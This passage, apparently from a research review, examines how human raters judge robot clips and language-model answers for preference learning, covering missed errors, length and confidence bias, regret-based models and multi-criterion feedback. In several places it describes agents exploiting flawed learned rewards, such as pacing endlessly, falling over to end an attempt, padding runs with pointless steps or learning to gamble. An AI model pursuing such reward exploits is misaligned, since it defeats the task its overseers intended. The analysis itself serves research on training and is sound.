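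Speech is only a partial stand-in for video because it delivers one word at a time, while a robot clip shows the legs, the body and the ground all at once. A rater watching the arms can therefore miss a slipping foot. The spoken responses also lasted much longer than a robot clip, which runs for a second or two and is easy to watch again. The clips in a pair usually have the same length, so length bias has no obvious counterpart in clip comparisons.

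### What response time and gaze add

A choice gives no indication of how carefully the rater compared the options. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the options are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is difficult to see. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one option over the other are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

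Here $\Delta$ is how much better the option is on careful reflection, $\beta$ is how much of that difference the rater notices, and $\eta$ is any bias unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the first answer.

Suppose $\eta$ is zero. A small difference of 0.2 that the rater sees fully, with $\beta = 1$, gives log odds of 0.2, so the better option wins 55% of the time. A large difference of 2 that the rater barely notices, with $\beta = 0.1$, gives the same result. The Bradley-Terry model treats both as near-ties. This could be a serious mistake when an answer is fluent but subtly wrong.

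More choices of the same kind don't solve the problem, because they only give a more precise estimate of the product of $\beta$ and $\Delta$. Even finding out which option is better takes many more choices when less of the difference affects the rater's choices. By Xing's formula, keeping the chance of error to 5% takes at least 2 choices when a difference of 2 has its full effect, and at least 82 when only a tenth of it does.

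Uneven attention can also make a ranking wrong. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. Most raters prefer A in both of its comparisons, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first because B beats C so often. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from language models, and found more inconsistency of this general kind than chance would explain. Those votes combine many people and prompts, which could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

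Response time can add information about how much two options differ. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Only 0.0001 bits of that concerned the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is little for one answer but could add up over thousands.

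People also tended to choose the option they looked at longer. When two bars were equally good, people had about a 71% chance of choosing the one they had looked at for an extra second. But people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it, as the PreferRead raters may have done when they went back to their chosen response. Gaze can show that a rater never looked at part of a response or clip, but it is much less reliable as a measure of what the rater liked.

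Judging bars is also far simpler than judging behaviour. The time raters spend on a text depends heavily on its length, and the time they spend on a clip depends on its duration, so both would need adjusting before they could indicate difficulty. PreferRead raters who disagreed read more slowly, which fits the pattern from the bars, but the difference was only about 7%. The bars were in plain view, so the experiment didn't include faults that people fail to notice. A rater who hesitates probably knows the choice is difficult, but one who has missed a false claim may answer quickly and confidently.

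## Which failures raters notice and which they miss

In both robot motion and text, some failures are obvious, some are visible but easy to overlook, and some don't show at all in what the rater sees. Anyone can spot a robot falling over or a garbled sentence. But a robot that squeezes a cup far too hard can look the same as one that holds it gently, just as a false claim can read like a true one, so a robot's failures are not always easier to spot than a language model's.

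| Evidence of the failure | Robot clip | Text |
|---|---|---|
| In view and striking | A walking robot falls over | A sentence is garbled |
| In view but easy to overlook | A can lightly hits the table | One step of an argument contradicts another |
| Not shown | A joint strains harder than it needs to | A cited article doesn't support the claim |

### Failures that stand out

For several of the 2017 robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues asked raters to look for obvious things, such as whether a pendulum was pointing up or a four-legged robot was standing. With the four-legged robot, the policy trained on human choices did much better than those trained on choices generated from the true reward. The researchers think this is because they told raters to prioritize standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. They trained only one policy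 on human choices for this task, so luck may have contributed.

Raters can see an event clearly and still be unsure how much it matters. In the *FARPLS* interviews, 12 people, few of whom knew much about robotics, each compared 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm moving a can from a table to a bin. They then watched recordings of their screens and explained their choices. All of them put either safety or efficiency first, but their criteria shifted as they learned what the robot could do. One rater first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because the robot would probably be unable to pick it up. He changed the priority he gave to collisions after seeing the robot knock a can over and pick it up anyway. Many raters also had trouble judging path length because they didn't know how long the robot's paths usually were. Fitting one reward model to all of a rater's choices assumes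 that the early and late ones followed the same standard.

Raters also notice awkward movement, even when a reward formula ignores it. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) had five volunteers compare pairs of animations of a simulated arm opening a window. Each animation had a score above it, from a formula that measures how close the hand is to the handle and how close the handle is to its open position. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring animation because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. They did so even though seeing the scores would probably have pushed them, if anything, towards the higher-scoring animation. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

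The volunteers may have noticed a real fault that the formula left out, since an indirect movement can waste time or bump into things. Or the movement may have looked odd but been harmless. A choice between two clips doesn't show which is true, so training would discourage the movement in either case.

### Failures in view that raters overlook

One of the 12 people interviewed for *FARPLS* did not notice a can lightly hitting the table. The camera angle can make such faults harder to see. All 12 preferred to watch from the front, but the researchers found a different angle better for collisions when they later picked out still images of key moments. They used a view from above to show how close the can came to the edge of the table.

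People reading text make similar mistakes. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), annotators looked for phrases in which a language model challenged or went along with a false statement in the user's question. These phrases made up a small part of each response, and disagreements often arose because one annotator had missed a phrase that they later agreed was there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. In the longer summaries, they marked similar numbers of errors (176 and 154) but often in different places. Their overlap was about 0.20 by one count and 0.34 by another, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Some of the mismatch may come from different ideas of what counts as an error.

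When raters give one verdict on a whole text, a single bad sentence may not change it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence, then combined the judgments in two ways. The strict method takes the lowest sentence score, so a summary with two accurate sentences and one false one gets 0. The lenient method takes the average, which gives the same summary 0.67.

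In two of the collections, the average matched the human labels better than the strict score did for all five models. In the other two, it did so for three of the five. This suggests that people often approved summaries that were mostly right.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but where all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries in the four collections. A human annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the sources and confirmed that 61 (78%) were unsupported. The true share of summaries with errors could be higher, because an error didn't count if even one model missed it. But some of the confirmed errors were stray web-page text, such as navigation menus, which a labeller might have noticed and ignored. The labels don't show whether a person missed an error or saw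 it and let it pass.

Faulty reasoning is also easy to miss. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short scenario was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had edited the others to leave out a step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

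| Explanation | Flagged as containing an error | Adjusted for false alarms | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 28% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 60% | 2.22 |

The adjustment assumes that 15.5% of people would report an error in any explanation, because that share reported one in the sound explanations. The share who actually noticed a contradiction is then (0.690 − 0.155) / (1 − 0.155), or about 0.63, so more than a third missed it even when asked directly about errors. People who only have to choose the better of two responses might miss more. But Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a worst case, because readers' own opinions can interfere with their judgment and there is often no clear right answer to check against, so people may do better in other subjects.

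### Failures that the clip or page leaves out

Some failures, such as excessive torque (the turning force at a robot's joints), leave no visible evidence. On a real robot, needless torque wastes energy and wears out parts. The standard versions of the 2017 robot tasks subtract points for large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person watching a video can't see torque. This made the comparison between human choices and the reward formula fairer, but it also means that the good results from human choices are no evidence that raters can teach a robot to avoid faults they can't see.

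People interviewed for *FARPLS* said they would consider contact force and power use if they had that information. One said they didn't know enough about robot arms to tell which joints used the most power, so a better video would not have been enough. In the later interface trial, 18 of the 21 raters using an ordinary display overlooked power use and 14 overlooked contact force, while none overlooked collisions. These figures are based on what raters said they had considered, and they don't show how often raters miss a failed attempt, because the robot succeeded in every video.

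Raters can sometimes tell that something is missing. In the pendulum task, the pendulum could move off the side of the screen, and the instructions told raters to expect to click "can't tell" often. If they could see one pendulum and it hadn't fallen, they were to prefer it to the one they couldn't see. Raters get no such warning of excessive torque or a misleading camera angle. In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, for example, the camera angle made a gripper seem to grasp an object when it hadn't.

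In text, few people in the study by Park and colleagues noticed when an argument was missing a step, perhaps because nothing on the page marks the gap. The researchers also suggest that readers may assume the writer left the step out because it was obvious. Missing steps were the most common error in explanations that six AI models wrote and the researchers did not edit.

A false citation may look normal, and a rater has to read the cited work to see that it doesn't support the claim. Broken code can be hidden in the same way. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One commented that an AI reviewer had found a problem in raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened. The problem, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. Another said an AI reviewer's finding seemed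 correct but had not read all the code to make sure. These are individual comments, and no recent experiment appears to have measured how often preference raters miss broken code.

Even reading all the code may not reveal a bug that violates only the conventions of a particular field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests of AI reviewers on such bugs. In one, a program for calculating part of an insurance premium always divides by 365 days, when the convention, which the code doesn't hint at, is to use the actual number of days. The reviewers found between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was, whereas Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. No people took part, but a rater who doesn't know the convention faces the same problem.

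Both robot motion and text can fail in obvious or hidden ways, though robot failures may be somewhat easier to notice. Physical mistakes often have visible consequences, such as a can dropped because of a weak grip, while a false sentence can leave the rest of a text looking sound. Hidden physical faults can also be easier to reveal. A simulator already calculates the torque at every joint, so software can display it next to the clip. To check a citation, someone has to find the source and read it.

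### How tone, style and length affect judgment

Confident wording can make people less likely to report even a visible error. Park and colleagues added words such as "might" to some explanations and "definitely" to others. People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These figures appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, but the effect was greatest for missing steps. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a similar problem in languages other than English.

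Tone barely changed how much people said they trusted the system, but noticing an error made a much bigger difference. On the seven-point scale, trust averaged 1.99 among people who caught an error and 3.12 among those who missed one. Sound explanations averaged 3.23, so a missed error did almost no damage to trust. Part of the gap may also exist because people who already distrusted the system looked harder for mistakes.

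Raters can prefer a text for its presentation even when it is no more accurate. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged two sets of notes on ableist language, one written by a person and the other by an AI system. They agreed with both about equally when judging individual sentences. When they compared the sets as a whole, 43.9% preferred the AI's, 23.4% preferred the person's, and the rest had no preference. The researchers attribute the difference to style and structure.

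Length has a similar influence. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters compared answers written to different levels of quality, such as excellent and good. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the worse answer to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of raters' advantage over chance in picking the better answer was associated with length. If raters had originally picked the better answer 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance would be associated with length. Length is not always misleading, though, because a better answer may need more room.

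The volunteers who rejected a clumsy-looking robot arm were also responding to style, and smooth movement might hide a fault much as fluent prose does. The experiments on tone and length changed one feature of a text at a time, but the window-opening study didn't do this with the robot's movement, so it can't show how strong the effect is.

### Directing raters' attention

The right aid depends on why raters miss a failure. If the evidence isn't in the clip, designers have to add it. The FARPLS interface, for example, includes charts of features such as contact force. If the evidence is there but easy to overlook, a display can make it more prominent. Annotators for *Pushback in a Haystack* saw one line of a response at a time, with the rest greyed out but readable, so they could concentrate on that line without losing the context. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents an interactive tool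 for finding errors in long AI reasoning, designed after a survey of nine experienced users.

Telling people what to look for is simpler, but it can produce false alarms. Park and colleagues saw this when they asked AI models to check the same explanations. With a general question about errors, the models caught 31% of missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. With a list of error types, they caught 79% and still wrongly flagged 20%. When asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. The researchers didn't test these questions on people.

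In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked suggestions from an AI system. When they had to correct every suggestion they marked as wrong, they corrected fewer and left more errors in place. The researchers saw a weak tendency to avoid work by not reporting errors, so raters may have noticed some of the errors they left unmarked.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) is the most direct test of guided attention with robots. In the study, 12 people compared paths for a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee. The arm was supposed to keep the cup upright, stay close to the table and keep away from both a laptop and a person. At the start of each task, the system had poor information about how much one goal mattered, either keeping away from the laptop or keeping away from the person. In half the conditions, participants saw a message that identified this goal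 and the system's uncertainty about it, and asked them to focus on it. The researchers also varied whether the system used that uncertainty to choose its questions. Each participant tried all four combinations, answering ten questions on each of two tasks in each combination.

To learn from the answers, the system used a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a separate attention weight for each feature of a path:

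$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)}{\exp \sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A) + \exp \sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(B)}$$

Here $\phi_l(A)$ measures feature $l$ of path A, such as its distance from the person. The weight $w_l$ is how much that feature matters, and $\beta_l$ is how much attention the rater pays to it. If $\beta_l$ is zero, the rater's choice gives no information about that feature. For torque in an ordinary video, $\beta_l$ is always zero, regardless of the instructions.

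Suppose path A stays further from the person, which is worth 1.0, and path B keeps the cup more upright, which is worth 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, a rater who gives both features full attention chooses A about 38% of the time, while a rater who considers only distance chooses A about 73% of the time. The second rater's answers give clearer information about distance, but none about how to weigh it against keeping the cup upright.

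After ten questions, the system had learned the intended goals significantly better when participants had received the message. Choosing questions with the uncertainty in mind also helped, and combining it with the message helped more than their separate effects would suggest. With the message, participants found the questions easier, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. But they did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no clear preference.

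These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers told the system which feature was uncertain, so its message always named the right one. In practice, the system would have to identify that feature itself, and a mistake would direct raters' attention to the wrong one. Participants also judged by goals the researchers had given them, so the study measured how well they conveyed those goals. A narrow focus might be more of a problem for people expressing their own preferences.

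One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues found a related problem in simulations with one uncertain feature, where the benefit of the message peaked after a few questions and then declined. Each answer added information about the named feature but none about how it compared with the rest. Because the model limits the overall size of the weights, increasing the weight on one feature eventually reduced the weights on features the system had already learned well. They suggest widening the focus as the uncertainty shrinks, but have not yet tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

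## What to ask the rater and how to turn the answers into a reward

Even a rater who looks at the right feature has to decide what makes one clip better than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car hits the wall. In the other, the car is about to crash but ends up with only a scrape. The first clip is better if only the events in it count, because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but the second is clearly better if the rater considers how well the car is driven or what will happen a second later.

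Raters asked "Which clip do you prefer?" can answer in any of these ways. Turning their answers into a reward requires assuming which way they used, and if that assumption is wrong, the robot can learn the wrong thing even from careful and honest answers.

### Outcomes, decisions and prospects

The standard formula assumes that raters judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards earned within the clip:

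$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t$$

To judge decisions or prospects, a rater also needs some idea of what could have happened and what comes next. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best possible policy would earn on average from situation $s$ onwards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same total if the policy has to start with action $a$. Regret adds up what each action in the clip gives away:

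$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big]$$

The best action has a regret of zero, and every mistake adds to the total. The change in expected return measures how much better or worse things stand at the end of the clip than at the start, counting the rewards earned on the way:

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Any of the three can go into the Bradley-Terry formula. Regret goes in with a minus sign, since less is better.

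Suppose a robot has to reach a goal four moves away and each move costs 1. In one clip it makes two moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes two moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard formula predicts that raters will split 50–50. The best possible total from the start is −4. After two moves towards the goal, the robot can still achieve that, so its regret is 0. After two moves away, it is six moves from the goal and can finish with −8 at best, so its regret is 4. The regret formula predicts that raters will prefer the first clip with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or about 98%, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

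When outcomes don't depend on chance, the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed. The two can differ in a lottery. For example, a ticket that costs 1 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying 100 loses 0.9 on average.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two moves away from it | −2 | −4 | 4 |
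| Buys a ticket and wins | 99 | 99 | 0.9 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Buys no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by regret, the winner made the same mistake as the loser. Either of the other measures would rate the winning clip by far the best of the three lottery clips, so a system trained on a few such clips could learn to gamble.

### Which measure fits people's choices

The 2022 study tested partial return against regret using a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. Moves cost 1, or 2 on brick, and squares can hold coins (worth 1) or roadblocks (costing 1). Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Participants learned these rules as sums of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting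 a sheep, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every path.

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, though neither predicted individual choices well. On choices held back for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving the option the rater chose a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the path that improved the van's prospects more.

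The choice of measure also affected learning. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret formula produced near-perfect driving more often than the other formula, but both produced it with several hundred choices.

Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected an extra batch of comparisons to help it. Without them, the resulting policy did worse than random driving. Choices between clips of equal length reveal only differences in reward. If the software adds 2 to the reward for every move, each three-move path gains 6 and every predicted choice stays the same. But a move that had a reward of -1 now has a reward of +1, so the van does best by driving around forever. The extra comparisons included paths that ended early, which gain less from the shift and so help rule it out. Regret avoids this problem because a shift that changes the best route also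 changes which moves count as mistakes.

These raters saw paths drawn on a map and knew exactly what everything was worth, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people judge a walking robot on video. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely on tasks they don't know well. The game tested this assumption to some extent, because the researchers designed it so that bad driving was obvious but the best route was hard to find.

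### What raters expect the robot to do next

Regret compares each action with what a perfect agent would do, but the robot may be far from perfect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the short road is worth 10, the long one 6, and driving off the cliff −100. For a perfect driver, the cliff road is better by 4. For a driver who goes over the edge 5% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so the long road is better. If raters favor the cliff road because an expert would take it, the car may learn to take a road it can't drive safely.

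Dandekar and colleagues' formula replaces the best policy with the one the rater imagines the robot will follow. In an experiment with people, they changed raters' beliefs about what the agent could do, and the raters' preferences changed significantly. In their simulations, which had no human raters, assuming a perfect agent was often worse than assuming a realistic one. In theory, the ideal rater would imagine the best policy that training on the given comparisons could produce. Nobody knows this policy in advance, so they use it only as a standard for measuring errors in raters' beliefs.

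The model that Assmus and colleagues used to analyse clip length is less demanding. It requires the rater to understand how the current policy behaves, which a person can learn by watching it. The rater who stopped treating a knocked-over can as a serious failure after seeing the arm pick one up was adjusting in this way. Showing raters a few complete attempts before they start might make their expectations more realistic, but with online feedback the policy keeps improving, so they would need fresh examples.

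### Changing how raters judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to get raters to follow the formula instead of fitting the formula to the raters. They used the delivery game again and tested three methods, each time randomly assigning people to a partial-return group, a regret group or a control group.

The most direct method was to show raters a number beside each path. For 39 people, it was the path's score so far (partial return), and for 43 it was the path's "opportunity cost" (regret). Another 42 saw no number. Nobody told the raters to use the numbers. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already have the reward and wouldn't need raters.

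The second method was to train raters. Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the measures and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12. They then judged 50 new pairs without help. The question also changed to match the training, for example by asking which path had the highest score so far, so the results combine the effects of training and wording.

In the third method, the researchers changed only the question they asked each group of nine people. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgments by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage judgments by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

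The table shows how often people's choices matched the measure that each method was meant to promote.

| Method | Measure | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
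| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers and training them both had large effects. Asking about immediate outcomes moved people about 10 percentage points towards partial return, but asking about decision-making made no reliable difference. This may be because people in the control groups already tended to follow regret without being asked about decisions.

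Training in regret did not carry over to a new game. After learning on the delivery grid, people judged paths for a spaceship, with different obstacles and rewards. Those trained in partial return applied it successfully, while those trained in regret did no better than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The regret group found it harder to focus, rating the difficulty 2.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group, and were less confident that they could work out the measure. But 2.4 is near the "very easy" end, so fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. Regret is also harder to work out than partial return on an unfamiliar map, because people have to find the best route from where the ship ends up as well as add up what it has already earned. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, but haven't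 tested this.

Raters who follow the formula more closely don't always produce a better policy. In the original training experiment, learning from the partial-return group's choices worked less well than learning from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem of constant shifts in reward. The partial-return raters also had doubts about their rule. They averaged 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, while raters trained in regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule.

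A further experiment added tunnels to the game that sent the van to another tunnel at random. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider both what the van had earned and where it ended up. The question barely increased agreement with the change in expected return (from 67.8% to 69.4%), but it unintentionally made the choices fit the regret formula significantly better. A new wording therefore needs testing on examples where the measures disagree and the developers know which clip each measure favours.

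All these groups except those in the first experiment were very small, and the significance tests compared individual choices, although each person made about 50. The researchers also removed the data of 33 of the 60 people in the main wording experiment because they understood the game poorly or weren't paying attention, so less carefully selected raters might respond differently to the same words.

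### Mistaking decision quality for reward

Most training software still assumes partial return, and it often works. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The software fits a score to each step so that raters tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. If raters judge by regret, the best-fitting scores are the optimal advantage, which is the negative of regret. In the example with the goal four moves away, the true reward for every move is −1, but the software learns 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away.

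If the software learns these scores exactly, the mistake does no harm, because the policy with the highest total still takes the best action everywhere. The robot can even learn faster, because the learned score penalises a bad move immediately, whereas with the true reward it has to discover that moving away means extra moves later. In simulations, policies did learn faster from such scores than from the true reward.

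The danger comes from errors in the scores, especially a constant added to every step. Suppose the software adds 1.5, which makes a move towards the goal worth 1.5 and a move away worth −0.5. One step away and one step back now earn 1.0, so a robot can pace forever and collect more than it would by reaching the goal. Subtracting a constant encourages the robot to end the attempt sooner. This does no damage when the robot ought to finish, but a robot that ought to keep walking could fall over to stop its losses, if a fall ends the attempt.

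Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, with a program giving regret-based answers. They compared policies that treated the learned scores as rewards with policies that took the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted which policy would be worse, based on whether going round in a loop gained or lost points. The mistake is therefore often harmless, but when it matters, the robot may avoid finishing a task or rush to end it.

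One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of a task, with every step after the end earning zero. This moves the score of the best action in each situation closer to zero, though not all the way. Another is to give every attempt the same fixed length, so the robot has no early ending to seek or avoid. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, which may partly explain why their robots learned well from a formula that describes people poorly.

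A developer who is confident that raters judge decisions can also skip the reward and have the agent choose the highest-scoring action. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses a related method that fits the policy to the raters' choices.

### Why single responses hide the difference

With language models, the choice between partial return and regret usually makes no difference to training. Since the usual method treats a whole response as one action with nothing after it, the value of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$ is just its reward, $r(x,y)$. The best achievable value, $V^*(x)$, is the same for both responses, so it cancels out:

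$$\text{regret}(y_2) - \text{regret}(y_1) = \big[V^*(x) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[V^*(x) - r(x,y_1)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on this difference, so both measures predict the same choices. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the predictions either, because every response has exactly one step and gains the same amount. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a response against better ones they imagine, and bases a training method on this. People may well think this way, but if both responses answer the same prompt and nothing follows, the imagined ideal is the same for each and cancels out.

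A conversation can continue after each response. For example, a user might ask for a training plan without mentioning a knee injury. One response gives a full plan, and the other asks about injuries first. The full plan has the better immediate outcome, but the question may lead to a better plan one turn later. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind ChatGPT and similar systems learned a reward from choices like this, then trained the model as if each conversation ended with its next response. If the learned score is a reward, ignoring later turns is hard to justify. If raters judge by regret, their choices already take later turns into account, and the model can safely pick the highest-scoring response each time.

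This explanation of why the training works depends on raters thinking ahead when they compare responses, and the evidence that they do comes from the delivery game. A rater who rewards the more complete answer is judging immediate outcomes, and the model may learn to answer when it should ask a clarifying question.

For an agent that works over many steps, the measures can rank runs differently, as they do for a robot. After six steps, an agent that starts editing code immediately may have made more visible progress than one that first reads the documentation, even if the second is more likely to finish the job properly. Showing raters complete runs removes part of the problem, because they can then see all the consequences. But results still depend partly on chance. One agent may succeed because a careless search happened to turn up the right page, while another searches sensibly and finds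 the website down. A rater who judges by results will prefer the first run, even though the second agent made better decisions.

Runs also differ in length, so adding a constant to every step's score can again affect what the agent learns. If training uses step scores that are all slightly too high, an agent can earn more by adding pointless steps, and if they are too low, it can do better by giving up early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be particularly useful for language models that make long series of decisions, but tested them only on grid games.

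### One overall verdict or several criteria

In the lottery example, judging outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, while judging decisions shows that buying a ticket is a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting the two kinds of judgment separately so that a system can learn from both. The same reasoning supports asking separately about qualities such as speed, care and accuracy, which a single verdict also mixes together.

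*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* gives an example from its toast-plating task. One robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. If half the raters care more about hygiene and half about the drop, their overall verdicts split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the two attempts equal scores. If the raters judge hygiene and dropping the toast separately, they can agree completely on both.

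The method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each criterion separately, giving each attempt one score per criterion. On the real robot, a single reward model takes the criterion's name as input along with the video frames, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as nearly the same criterion. The scores then become part of the robot's instructions. The policy trains on good and bad attempts, each labelled with its scores for hygiene, smoothness and so on, and during use the operator asks for high scores. Nobody has to merge the criteria into one number, and the operator can change the priorities without retraining the robot.

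The researchers compared this method with one based on overall verdicts on four tasks with a real robot arm, giving each method 20 attempts per task. Both methods used about the same number of judgments, except on the shorts task, where collecting as many overall verdicts would have cost too much.

| Task | Success with overall verdicts | Success with several criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 77% | 94% |
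| Plating toast | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 34% | 75% |

The cube task exaggerates the gap. Its target could be any of three bowls, and the operator can specify which one through the criteria but not through a single score for overall quality. Without that task, the averages are still 39% and 73%. In a simulated task of putting two objects into the right boxes, the results were 79% and 84%, a difference well within the margin of error. Policies trained on overall verdicts put the objects in the right places in that task but often dropped them from too high.

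Raters wrote their own criteria only for the toast task, where they came up with 41 different labels. The researchers chose the criteria for the other three real tasks. The experiment supports asking about several qualities, but it doesn't show that raters' own criteria are better than a developer's list. Developers may also have to update their list as the robot improves. In the shorts task, early judgments were mostly about whether each fold had happened, and later ones were more often about wrinkles and alignment.

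For text, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected 119,890 judgments from 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Participants chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed language models side by side. After at least three turns, they named an overall winner and compared the models on four criteria: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety.

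The rankings by criterion showed differences that the overall ranking did not. Of the 28 models, Grok 3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for communication style. A developer could not tell from the overall ranking alone which of the two to improve. Petrova and colleagues used the judgments to rank models, not to train one, so their study has no text result to compare with the robots' success rates.

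People found some criteria much harder to judge than others. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of overall verdicts. Petrova and colleagues describe the safety criterion as ambiguous. Another likely reason is that people chose their own topics, and a chat about recipes or holidays gives neither model much chance to behave unsafely. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compared research proposals, ties were also more common on the significance of the idea (19.2%) than on overall quality (10.6%). To get useful answers about safety, developers probably need to choose prompts that raise a safety issue, just as a robot has to carry something fragile before raters can judge how careful it is.

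Raters can also say how strongly they prefer one option. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a set of text comparisons in which 227 crowdworkers judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and marked preferences as slight or clear. Reward models that used these labels did better than those that estimated preference strength from response time, which was a poor measure of it in this data.

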